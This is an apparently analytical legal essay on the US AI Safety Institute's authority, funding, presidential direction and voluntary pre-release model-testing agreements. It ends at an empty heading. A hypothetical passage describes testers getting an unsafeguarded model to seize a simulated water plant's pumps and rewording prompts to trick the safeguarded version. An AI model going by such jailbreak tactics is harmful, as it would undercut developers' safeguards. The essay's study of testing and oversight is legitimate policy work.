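Commerce announced the institute before Congress had set aside any money for it. In a January 2024 letter, a bipartisan group of senators asked the leaders of the subcommittee that handles Commerce's budget for $10 million "for the establishment of" the institute. After the first appointments, in February, VentureBeat reported that the source of the institute's funding was still unclear.

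In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich and Republican Senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds welcomed $10 million in "initial funding" in the fiscal 2024 spending bill. They said the money was to "establish" the institute, which Commerce had already announced four months earlier.

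The legal effect of the $10 million depends partly on where Congress wrote it. Appropriations acts usually give an agency such as NIST a few large sums for broad purposes. Smaller amounts for particular offices normally appear in an explanatory statement that accompanies the act but is not part of its text. For that year, it is the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024). In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such accompanying documents do not bind an agency in spending a lump sum. The Court let the Indian Health Service close a programme for disabled children that it had paid for from general funds, although committee reports had repeatedly mentioned the programme. Agencies ordinarily follow these instructions anyway, because the same committees write next year's budget. But an office funded from a lump sum has much less protection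 than one whose funding Congress has fixed in the act itself.

Funding an office is also different from authorising its work. The two are easy to confuse because section 278h-1 includes an "authorization of appropriations", in which Congress approved sums for NIST's AI work: $64 million for fiscal 2021, rising to $85.18 million for 2024 and $93.7 million for 2025. These figures are closer to a recommended budget than to a payment. The institute's $10 million was less than an eighth of the 2024 figure, so its cost was well within the scale of AI work that Congress had contemplated. The figures end with fiscal 2025, but the section's duties and permissions have no expiry date.

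Congress can approve a programme of doubtful legal authority after the fact by funding it, but courts require clear evidence that Congress meant to do so. The leading example is *Ex parte Endo* (1944), about the wartime detention of Japanese Americans. The government conceded that some detained citizens were loyal, but argued that Congress had approved their detention by funding the agency that held them. The Supreme Court refused to infer approval from money for the agency's overall programme, because an appropriation must plainly show that Congress meant to grant the precise power claimed.

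By that standard, providing $10 million to establish an office does not show that Congress had approved tests for biological weapons, let alone advice on release dates. By contrast, the later House bill to codify the center would require NIST's director to establish it and would list its purposes in law, according to the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

### A contact for the department or for the government

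In its 2016 order, years before Biden's memorandum, the Commerce Department told NIST to serve as the department's "general point of contact and communication" with scientists and engineers in the United States and abroad. AI developers employ many scientists and engineers, so a Secretary of Commerce hardly needed new authority to make NIST the developers' point of contact.

That contact represented only the Commerce Department, however. The Secretary of Commerce can choose which of the department's staff deal with Anthropic, but has no such authority over the NSA's staff. Neither section 272 nor Truman's plan lets the Secretary require the Energy Department to hand over its test results within 30 days. Congress lets NIST cooperate with other agencies on standards and advise them on technical problems, but those agencies may decline the advice. To give the whole government one primary contact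 for testing, Commerce needed either the other agencies' agreement or an instruction from someone with authority over all of them.

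## How far a president can direct a standards agency

Biden gave Commerce and the other agencies their common instruction in a memorandum, which executive branch lawyers treat as equal to an executive order.

### Memoranda and executive orders

In January 2000, President Bill Clinton's White House counsel asked whether a presidential directive has less legal effect than an executive order. Randolph Moss, acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that it does not. According to his opinion, *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), the legal effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, whatever the document is called. Moss noted that in 1945 the department had treated an informal letter from President Franklin Roosevelt as a directive with "the force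 and effect of law".

Moss also advised that a directive stays in force after its author leaves office, until a later president acts, unless the document provides otherwise. On that view, Trump did not end the 2024 memorandum when he revoked the 2023 order, because they were separate directives. Biden evidently hoped the memorandum would last, since in section 6 he told the heads of Commerce and six other bodies to report on their work under it every year for at least five years.

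Not every document from a president binds agencies. The Justice Department's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009) concludes that four undated pages from President Lyndon Johnson to the heads of departments and agencies did not bind anyone, because Johnson had never issued them as a directive and nobody at the time had understood them to have legal effect. Biden's memorandum easily meets that test because he dated it, addressed it to the Secretary of Commerce and more than twenty other officials, and told them what they "shall" do.

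These opinions are the executive branch's own advice, and courts need not follow them. Even if a memorandum has the same legal force as an executive order, that force is limited by the president's authority over its subject.

### Truman and the steel mills

The leading case on that authority also began with an order to a Secretary of Commerce. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over the country's steel mills because he feared a strike would stop production. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize the mills.

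Courts still use the scheme that Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. It is weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, because he then has only his own constitutional powers, less any that Congress has over the matter. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in what Jackson called "a zone of twilight", where it is uncertain whether he has the power to act.

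One memorandum can contain instructions of all these kinds, so the question has to be asked of each instruction separately.

### What section 8 preserved

In section 8(a) of the White House's 2024 memorandum, Biden stated that nothing in the document should "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law gives a department or agency, or its head. The Energy Department, for example, controls access to restricted data on nuclear weapons under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. If the institute had asked for test results containing such data, the department would have had to give that act priority over Biden's 30-day deadline for sharing results.

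Section 8(a) also preserved the budget functions of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' spending plans. Biden gave the institute more work without deciding how much money the administration would request for it.

The rest of section 8 contains the usual clauses on applicable law, appropriations and enforceable rights. If part of section 3.3 had gone beyond NIST's statutes, the applicable-law clause would have required the institute's staff not to carry it out.

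Section 8 doesn't settle whether an official with a lawful choice must choose as the president directs. NIST's director had discretion over model testing both before and after the memorandum, so it remained unclear whether he could use it differently from the way Biden wanted. Attorneys general have given presidents conflicting answers to this kind of question since the 1820s.

### Four orders a president might give

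A president may tell an agency how to use its discretion, divide work among agencies, or try to bind people outside the government. These acts require different amounts of legal authority. Four hypothetical orders, the last about money, illustrate the differences.

Congress permitted NIST to do research on the safety of AI systems, so a president has a strong legal case for ordering it to put model testing ahead of other optional work. He would be choosing among activities that Congress has already allowed. But he cannot excuse NIST from its mandatory duties. *Presidential Administration* (2001), a defence of presidential control that Elena Kagan wrote before she joined the Supreme Court, notes that when Congress imposes such a duty, the president must give it effect just as the official must.

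Congress provided in 15 U.S.C. § 278h-1 that NIST "shall participate" in developing AI standards. A president could therefore move NIST engineers from an optional research project to model testing, but could not withdraw NIST from standards work altogether to free up more engineers.

An order telling agencies to send the institute their test results divides work inside the executive branch, and even people who take a narrow view of presidential power generally accept such orders. The Constitution allows the president to require written opinions from department heads about their duties. Peter Strauss, a Columbia law professor who opposes Kagan's broader claims, regards coordination as common ground. In *Overseer, or “The Decider”?* (2007), he observes that presidents have used executive orders and OMB directives to set up coordinating arrangements that are mostly uncontroversial.

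The Constitution's text refers to opinions given to the president, whereas Biden wanted results sent to the institute, an office in Commerce. The difference is small because the institute was to summarise those results for him every year. Having the results sent to the institute was also the memorandum's largest addition to what Commerce could do on its own.

A presidential order to "give the institute your model" would be directed at a company. Wording it as an instruction to NIST to obtain the model would not avoid the question of whether the president has the power to compel the company. Truman also worded his order to seize the steel mills as an instruction to an official, but the companies still lost control of their mills, and the Court still asked who had given him the power to take them.

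The NIST statute would make this order harder to defend because section 278h-1 refers to voluntary standards and a voluntary risk framework. It also requires NIST's director to write guidance on "voluntary data sharing arrangements" among industry, research centres and federal agencies. A court could reasonably conclude that forced sharing under the same section went against Congress's implied will, which would put the order in Jackson's weakest category. That conclusion is open to challenge, because data sets are not models and Congress may not have considered unreleased models in 2021. At best, the president would be in Jackson's "zone of twilight". He would need a different statute, and those that bind companies are mainly administered by other offices.

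A president cannot order NIST to spend more than Congress has provided. The Constitution forbids the government to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend or commit more than the amount appropriated. Suppose NIST has planned to spend $10 million on the institute and the president orders tests that would raise the cost to $14 million. If Congress gave NIST a lump sum for research, the director might take the other $4 million from a different project within that sum. If Congress wrote the $10 million limit into the appropriations act, or if NIST has already committed the rest of the lump sum, the director must refuse, though the president can ask Congress for more money.

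### When a statute names the official

The order to put testing first would be routine if NIST's director obeyed it. Suppose instead that he thinks the tests are poor science and declines to run them. In section 278h-1(b), Congress gave the power to support this research to "the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", without mentioning the president. (Where the section refers to "the Institute", it means NIST.)

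Kagan had worked in Clinton's White House, where she saw him use formal directives to tell agencies to issue rules and guidance. She defended the practice without claiming that the Constitution gives a president complete control of the executive branch. She accepted that Congress may reserve a decision for an official alone, but argued that it seldom does. When Congress gives discretion to an executive official without mentioning the president, she would presume that the official remains subject to the president's direction.

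Her main reason is that Congress knows how the executive branch works. The president nominates these officials, can dismiss them and can demand reports from them, so Congress legislates knowing that he may also give them instructions. She compares this to naval regulations that put a captain in charge of a ship, which nobody would read as stopping the captain's own commander from giving him orders. Likewise, a statute that gives a power to the Secretary of Commerce excludes the Secretary of Labor, but it may leave open whether the president can direct how the power is used.

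Kagan admitted that in most cases Congress probably has no intention either way about presidential control. She would then presume that Congress allowed it, because she thought it produced better government. Voters can see and judge a president, but they can hardly follow decisions made deep inside an agency.

Strauss argues that Congress's choice of a decision-maker is part of the law that the president must faithfully execute. On this view, the president may question the official, press his own view and usually dismiss an official who resists, but he may not make the decision himself. Strauss finds support in the Constitution's reference to written opinions, which lets the president ask officials about their duties but does not say he may command how they perform them.

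His best example is from the 1830s, when President Andrew Jackson wanted to move the government's deposits out of the Bank of the United States. By statute, that decision belonged to the Secretary of the Treasury. One secretary declined and Jackson replaced him. The next, William Duane, also refused, saying that Congress had given him the discretion and required him to explain how he used it. Jackson dismissed Duane in September 1833 and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order. The Senate censured Jackson and rejected Taney's nomination to the Treasury. If Jackson had been free to sign the order himself, he could have avoided the public fight with his secretaries.

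The difference between the two positions matters in practice, even though a president who can dismiss an official can usually get his way, because the president may not want to lose that official. Strauss gives the example of Roosevelt, who wanted to allow a sale of helium to Germany before the Second World War. Robert Jackson, later the justice in the steel case, advised him that the decision belonged to Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior. Ickes would not permit the sale, and Roosevelt accepted the refusal rather than lose Ickes. Strauss also thinks that an official who believes the decision is hers will examine it more carefully than one who believes she must obey.

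Kagan said that her reading would fail if Congress sometimes expressly made an official's power subject to the president's control, because its silence elsewhere would then suggest that it did not intend the president to have that control. She knew of no statutes that did this. Stack (2006), in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws*, argues that Congress has long passed such statutes, and concludes that a president may direct the administration of a law only if the law names him. A later essay, *Another Word on the President's Statutory Authority Over Agency Action*, presents further evidence on the wording of statutes and supports Kagan's reading, except for independent agencies. Stack's evidence seems to address Kagan's test more directly, but it does not answer her argument about which presumption leads to better government.

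### Applying the dispute to NIST

On Kagan's reading, Biden could direct NIST's director to test frontier models, because NIST is an ordinary executive agency and Congress did not exclude the president from section 278h-1. Strauss's reading would legally leave that decision to the director, though Biden could ask for the tests, coordinate them with other agencies' work and look for a new director if the current one refused.

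Some of the wording favours Strauss more than a plain "may" would. Congress allowed NIST to study any further area "deemed by the Director to be critical" to trustworthy AI, and to make contracts on terms the director considers appropriate. Kagan relies on *Myers v. United States* (1926), where the Supreme Court suggested that a president might be unable to overrule an official on duties "peculiarly and specifically committed" to that official's discretion. These provisions call for the director's own judgement, which comes fairly close to that description. If a test for biological weapons depended on the director finding the subject critical to trustworthy AI, even someone who accepts Kagan's presumption might hesitate to let the president make that finding instead.

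The instruction in section 3.3 avoids part of this problem because Biden addressed it to the Secretary of Commerce. Section 272, NIST's broader statute, gives its powers to the Secretary acting through the director, so the Secretary is one of the officials Congress named for work under section 272. But Congress didn't name the president there either, so his own position is unchanged.

The words "national security" in the memorandum's title might have helped Biden, because presidents have wider authority in foreign affairs and as commander in chief. Strauss expressly leaves both out of his argument. This wider authority might support an order to the NSA to test models for cyberattacks. It gives less support for directing a civilian research programme that Congress created by statute, even if the results interest the military.

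The Supreme Court changed the background to this debate in June 2026, when it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that the Court upheld Trump's dismissal of two members of the Federal Trade Commission without the cause the statute required. The Court also overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent protecting such officials, with a possible exception for agencies that exercise no executive power. Kagan, who in 2001 had taken that precedent as settled, was one of the three dissenters.

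The decision changes little for NIST's director, who had no comparable protection against dismissal. The case was about removal, so it did not directly decide whether a president may take over a choice that Congress gave to someone else. Still, the majority's reasoning favours presidential control. In a passage quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts described officials as "subordinates who exercise the President's power". Strauss would say that some of that power comes from Congress and belongs to the official.

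### An official who agrees

This legal question caused no trouble in October 2024, because Commerce wanted the role and the institute already had its agreements with developers. When an official would make the same choice without an order, Kagan and Strauss reach the same result, though Kagan would call the choice obedience to a valid direction and Strauss would call it the official's own decision.

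Strauss gives an example from the George H. W. Bush administration, when OMB and the Department of Agriculture wanted the Food and Drug Administration to soften its planned food labels to suit the meat industry. Bush was puzzled to hear that he could not simply make the decision and have the department carry it out. He ultimately chose the labels that the FDA generally favoured, and the FDA commissioner and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who had been ready to resign, stayed.

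Even when the president and the agency agree, the question can matter later. If the president's order is revoked, an official who took on a task only because of it no longer has a reason to continue, while one who chose the task under her own statute can continue unless a new president tells her to stop. The record before October 2024 suggests that Commerce had chosen to deal with developers under its own statute, although its officials were also following Biden's 2023 order.

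### Who could have sued

The Heritage Foundation's *The Use and Abuse of Executive Orders and Other Presidential Directives* notes that many directives are difficult to challenge in court. Biden's designation of the institute as primary contact would have been especially difficult to challenge because it took nothing from anyone, and a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The steel companies, by contrast, had an obvious injury because they had lost control of their mills.

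A developer that disliked the arrangement could decline to take part. If it agreed to a test and later regretted it, its complaint would be about the agreement or how officials had handled its model. An official who leaked secrets from an unreleased model might well cause an injury that a court could recognise, but the court could deal with the leak without deciding whether Biden had been entitled to choose the institute as the contact.

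Competitors would have had a slightly stronger case. If the institute tested OpenAI's model but had no staff to test a smaller company's, and customers began to treat government testing as a mark of quality, the smaller company might claim lost sales. It would have to prove that customers left because the institute had not tested its model. Even then, it would do better to argue that NIST had treated it unfairly than to challenge the choice of the institute as contact, since another office might also have been short of staff.

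If the NSA thought that Commerce was asking for too much, it would normally take the disagreement to OMB or the Office of Legal Counsel, which Strauss identifies as the offices that handle conflicts over agencies' authority. Section 8 gave advocacy groups that wanted more tests no right to enforce the memorandum. A member of Congress who objected to the whole arrangement would have done better to seek a spending restriction than a court order.

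Section 8 would not have blocked every lawsuit, because Biden could decline to create new rights but could not use a memorandum to cancel rights people already had under the Constitution or a statute. A company forced to surrender a model could have sued based on those existing rights. It would probably have sued the official carrying out the order, as the steel companies did when they won an injunction against the Secretary of Commerce. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for suits against agencies, does not cover the president.

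Judges have occasionally stopped a White House from influencing officials the president could fire. Strauss discusses *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), which followed allegations that the first President Bush had secretly told committee members how to vote on an exemption from the Endangered Species Act. The federal appeals court held that the ban on private communications in such proceedings covered the president and his staff. Congress had required the committee to base its decision on a formal record, but it set no similar requirement for NIST's choice of research, so Biden's open instruction to Commerce did not raise the same problem.

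A legal challenge might have been more promising later, if another agency had made the institute's safety guidance binding. A company subject to the new rule could then have challenged it and asked for the reasons behind it. According to Strauss, courts do not accept political pressure as a substitute for an agency's own explanation. But the judges would have been reviewing the rule, and could have decided the case without settling who should be the government's contact for AI developers.

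### Security work at a neutral agency

NIST's usefulness depends partly on other people's confidence that its measurements do not favour the government of the day. A president who gives it security work may weaken that confidence, even if the order is lawful and no one can sue to block it.

Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017), a post on an environmental law blog, makes a related criticism of Kagan. It focuses on matters that require scientific expertise, and notes that the second Bush administration tended to overrule agency scientists and that Obama's occasionally did too, for example over the morning-after pill. The post discusses agencies in general, not NIST. Strauss quotes a similar worry from the political scientist Edward Corwin, who feared that Congress could not rely on an official's trained judgement if a president could always replace it with his own.

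The concern with the institute is that one office served two audiences. In section 278h-1(d), Congress asked NIST to help ensure that AI standards come from "transparent and consensus-based processes that are open to all stakeholders". The memorandum also directed the institute to run security tests and report the results to the White House. A foreign company negotiating a standard with NIST might wonder whether a proposed benchmark reflected good measurement or American security policy.

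A president can tell a standards agency what to measure without dictating what it finds. In section 3.3, Biden named risks and set deadlines but left most of the testing methods to the institute. He also asked it to report on whether its "science-based tools and methods" were adequate, which invited its staff to admit weaknesses. And because the law requires NIST to participate in open standards work, he could not have replaced that work with closed security testing.

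This reply is convincing for a published benchmark, since a sceptical company can run the benchmark itself and compare the results. It is less convincing for tests on an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot access the model and may never see the results. They have to trust the institute's staff and whatever the White House chooses to disclose.

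## Why testing depended on the developers' consent

Before an AI model's release, the only copies are on computers that its developer owns or rents. The institute had no power to demand a copy, inspect the computers, license the release or penalise a company that refused to cooperate. Biden accordingly told the institute, in subsection 3.3(e)(i) of the White House's 2024 memorandum, only to "pursue" its first tests, "subject to private sector cooperation". The institute could therefore have complied by asking developers to cooperate, even if they had all refused.

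Without a legal power to demand access to a model, testers need the developer's consent. In theory, a developer could also agree to hold back a model until the institute was satisfied, and to pay damages if it broke that promise, which would partly substitute for a licence or a fine. NIST's announcements describe access, research and feedback, and nothing in them suggests that any developer made such a promise.

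The Trump administration also relied on consent. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, Lutnick's June 2025 plan for the renamed office included voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. Such a memorandum sets out how the parties intend to work together. Its wording determines whether it is binding, and agencies often use this kind of document for arrangements they do not expect to enforce in court.

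NIST announced that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, which is looser than a promise to deliver them. NIST did not explain who would decide whether a model was "major", how long testers would have before release, or whether they would get the finished version. A company that delivered a model two days before launch might have kept to the agreement, but the testers would have had little time to test it.

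The companies also agreed to joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to them in collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST's announcement does not cover how long the agreements would last, how a party could leave, or whether anyone would publish the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later criticised the agreements because they did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer.

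Both companies presented the arrangement as useful to them. In *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, Alder reports that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said the institute's expertise would help the company identify and reduce risks. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that June and shared the results with the American one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

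### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that the parties to the earlier partnerships had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, Trump's policy programme of July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as every major American frontier developer, but this leaves out Meta.

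NIST did not name the legal form of the new agreements. It said that they allowed testing in classified settings and that evaluators from across the government could take part. It also said that the agreements were drafted with the "flexibility" to respond to rapid advances in AI. Without reading the text, outsiders can't tell whether this means that the parties can add a new kind of test without signing a new agreement, or that the agreements fix very few duties.

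| What NIST announced | Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Memorandum of understanding | Not stated |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluation before release and assessment after it |
| Classified testing | Not stated | Yes |
| Time for testing before release | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duration and right to withdraw | Not stated | Not stated |
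| Publication of results | Not stated | Not stated |

A developer could probably have stopped supplying models without much legal risk, whatever the agreements say about withdrawal. If the agreements were only statements of intent, stopping would not have broken any obligation. If they were binding contracts, the government could have sued, but courts usually award money for a broken contract, and the loss from a missed test would be hard to calculate.

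NIST also claimed that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure is the institute's own and may count several tests of the same model. The statement does not list the models or show how many evaluations took place before release, when a developer could most easily have acted on the results.

### How a CRADA would protect a developer

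A developer that lets officials test an unreleased model risks exposing its secrets. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a competitor or a journalist, can ask an agency for its records. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can reduce that risk.

Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code defines a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) as an agreement in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute to specified research or development. The laboratory may provide the partner with staff, equipment and other resources, but not money. The work must fit the laboratory's mission, and an ordinary purchase contract doesn't qualify. Model testing fits this definition fairly well if it counts as research, since the institute supplies the testers and the developer supplies the model.

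Suppose a developer explains to the institute how its model filters out dangerous questions about biology. The institute's staff then try to get past the filter and succeed in 30 of 100 attempts. The filter's design is the developer's information. If it is a trade secret or confidential commercial information, section 3710a forbids the laboratory to disclose it, and the ban has no time limit.

The 30 percent failure rate needs separate protection because government staff produced it. FOIA's exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information covers what an agency obtains from others, so it might not cover the agency's own findings. Section 3710a lets the laboratory's director protect the results of joint work for up to five years, and exempt them from FOIA, if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. The agency can extend this protection to a total of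 up to 30 years if the information could reasonably need that long to reach commercial use. Congress gave nuclear technology as an example.

The director "may" protect results but does not have to, so a careful developer would want a promise of protection in the agreement. That promise would make the developer more willing to take part, but it would also let the institute withhold the model's failure rate from the public for five years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

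A CRADA would leave two points unresolved for the developer, because section 3710a does not specify whether giving information to another agency counts as disclosure and does not stop a regulator from using what it receives. The parties would have to settle both in the agreement. The section also allows a laboratory to accept money from its partner, which could compromise the laboratory if it is testing the partner's product. Congress required agencies that use CRADAs to review their rules on conflicts of interest. NIST's announcements do not mention any payments from developers.

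It is not publicly known whether the institute used CRADAs for the 2024 or 2026 agreements. An agreement titled "memorandum of understanding" could still be a CRADA, because Congress defined a CRADA by its contents. But a general framework for access may be too vague to count as "specified" research. The parties could also have signed a framework first and a CRADA for each project later. Section 3710a requires each agency to keep a record of its CRADAs, so Commerce's record should show whether these agreements are among them, but the section does not require Commerce to publish that record.

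Better testing methods might make these legal protections less important. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the institute began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If testers can measure a model without seeing how it works, they will have fewer of its developer's secrets to protect.

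### A developer that releases anyway

Suppose a developer that has an agreement with the institute plans to release a model on 1 June 2025, with Biden's memorandum still in force. On 8 May it gives the institute's testers access to the version customers will use, which refuses most harmful requests. The testers ask for a version without those safeguards to learn what the model could do if somebody removed or defeated them.

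A developer could refuse to provide another version of its model. The institute could then test the version it had and report that it could not measure the model's full abilities, or it could decline to test. It could not inspect the developer's computers to find the other version.

Suppose instead that the developer agrees. The testers ask the unrestricted model to break into a simulated water plant, and it takes control of the pumps in 6 of 20 attempts. On 22 May the institute sends this result to the developer and the national security adviser, as subsection (e)(i) requires, and shares it with other agencies where appropriate. It recommends that the developer delay the release for a month and strengthen the safeguards.

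The developer replies that the version for customers refused all 20 requests. This objection is serious because customers will not get the version that attacked the water plant. The institute can respond by rewording the requests to try to trick the customers' version into helping. If that works, the developer has a specific fault to repair, and the institute can test the repair. If the developer still insists on 1 June, the institute cannot stop it because it has no compulsory powers. White House officials can put pressure on the company, and another office may have powers to compel it.

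The institute might consider warning the public on 31 May. Under a CRADA it could not reveal the developer's trade secrets, and it might have promised to keep the test results confidential. If the agreement did not mention publication, the institute would have a better case for publishing its own findings with the developer's confidential information removed, although its superiors at Commerce could object. A detailed warning might also help attackers learn how to use the model.

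The institute has slightly more freedom after 1 June. Its staff can use the model as customers do and publish what they learn that way more easily, because it does not come from confidential access. The institute can also describe the dispute in its annual report to the president. As a last resort it could end the agreement, but this would hurt the institute more than the developer, because the institute would lose early access to the next model and the developer had just ignored its advice.

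### Reasons to keep testing voluntary

Voluntary testing has given the institute access that a legal requirement might not have secured. NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Congress could require companies to provide such versions, but the statute would have to define them, and a reluctant company could supply the least revealing model that met the definition. A company that wants to know what its model can do has reason to give testers the most useful version.

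Developers may also be more candid with people who cannot punish them. An engineer can tell the institute that a safeguard often fails without giving a regulator evidence for a fine. But this advantage depends on what the institute does with the information. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and NIST's AI statute does not stop a regulator from using what those evaluators learn, so a cautious company might still have its lawyers review its answers.

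Agreements are also faster to make than regulations. The institute had two within ten months of Commerce announcing plans to create it. An agency head who wants the chance to reject a CRADA normally has 30 days to do so, whereas a regulation normally has to go through public comment. The parties can also revise an agreement when models change, as they did with the 2024 agreements.

NIST points to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe security improvements they made after evaluations by the American and British institutes. These posts are good evidence that advice can change a product without legal force. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because companies have little reason to write about advice they rejected.

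Companies may also find NIST easier to work with than other parts of the government. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that the institute's technical and national security expertise complemented the company's own tests, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement while two lawsuits in its dispute with the federal government were ongoing. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic might have been less willing to share its models if the Pentagon had been its main contact for testing.

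However, companies may have been under pressure to consent. The day before the May 2026 announcement, news reports suggested that the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of models before release. A company might volunteer for tests partly to show that a mandatory system is unnecessary, so the possibility of legislation or an order may have helped the institute get consent.

### Objections

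A company can choose whether to submit a model, when, and which version. The company with the most alarming model may have the strongest reason to withhold it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about the voluntary framework in Trump's 2026 order, which the White House completed that August. If major developers decline to take part, officials will not see their models. Officials can learn little about those models from forty evaluations of cooperative companies' models.

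A company that cooperates still does not have to follow the institute's advice. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that federal agencies have no legal duty to listen to the institute either. A correct finding might therefore influence neither the company nor the officials who could restrain it.

Keeping the agreements and results secret can also mislead customers. If a company advertises that the government tested its model, customers may assume that the model passed, even if the company gave the testers a weak version for three days or ignored their main recommendation. In a November 2026 report on the institute, the Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can buy a car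 that is already on sale, whereas testers need a developer's help to examine an unreleased model. The institute could at least publish the terms of its agreements without revealing how any model works.

Serena Oduro (2025) of the research organisation Data & Society argues in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* that by making the renamed office "industry's primary point of contact", Lutnick moved it away from its earlier mission of also working with academics and civil society. The change was smaller than this suggests, because Biden had already made the institute the primary contact for developers in 2024. Oduro herself describes an earlier imbalance. At NIST's first workshop on the planned institute, in November 2023, she asked for civil society's concerns to be part of every working group. NIST did not take up the proposal, and the group on society and technology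 became one on safety and security. Her concern about the institute's closeness to industry also applies to consent. The institute needs companies' permission to run its tests but does not need the public's cooperation, so it has a reason to keep companies happy.

The developers disagreed about whether testing should remain voluntary. In March 2025, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Google told the administration that Commerce and NIST could lead in creating voluntary evaluations for major AI risks. Anthropic said that developers should be required to test their systems for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI posed them. Much of that evidence would have to come from tests, so under Anthropic's proposal the government might need companies to volunteer for testing before it had grounds to require it.

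Many arguments for voluntary testing are really arguments against giving the institute power to block releases. Congress could require developers to give the institute access to their models but leave them free to reject its advice. This would stop a company from hiding its most alarming model, but it would not make the company candid or willing to supply a version without safeguards, so the institute would probably still need agreements to get that cooperation.

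### Britain's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, also has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that it has more influence within its government than the American institute has in Washington. It contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

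The British institute has much more money and staff than the American one. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times the American institute's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times the American one. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts the American institute's 2026 funding as about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan, whereas the Associated Press counts only the annual $10 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

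Transformer also compared the safety documents that developers released alongside their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the American one found. This suggests, but does not prove, that the British institute was more productive. The American institute may have found classified problems that companies could not publish, and the two institutes had worked together on earlier evaluations.

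If the British institute is as effective as Transformer suggests, the lack of legal power cannot fully explain the American institute's weakness. A larger staff can test more models in the short time before release, and a company is more likely to offer access if the testers regularly find faults that its own engineers missed. But even with more money, the British institute still depends on consent, and a company could reject its advice and release a model anyway, just as it could in the United States.

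Closeness to political leaders may be harder to copy. Transformer's evidence for British influence includes Leung's role as the prime minister's adviser. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three of the American institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported that some critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the institute more attention and money. The critics also had reason to worry because the institute had stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders could not check whether anyone had changed its findings.

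## Which offices could compel developers, and under what laws

The institute could only ask developers for access to their models, but other offices, including one in the same department, could compel developers to do certain things. In section 4.2 of his 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries, drafted the detailed reporting rule.

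### What companies had to report

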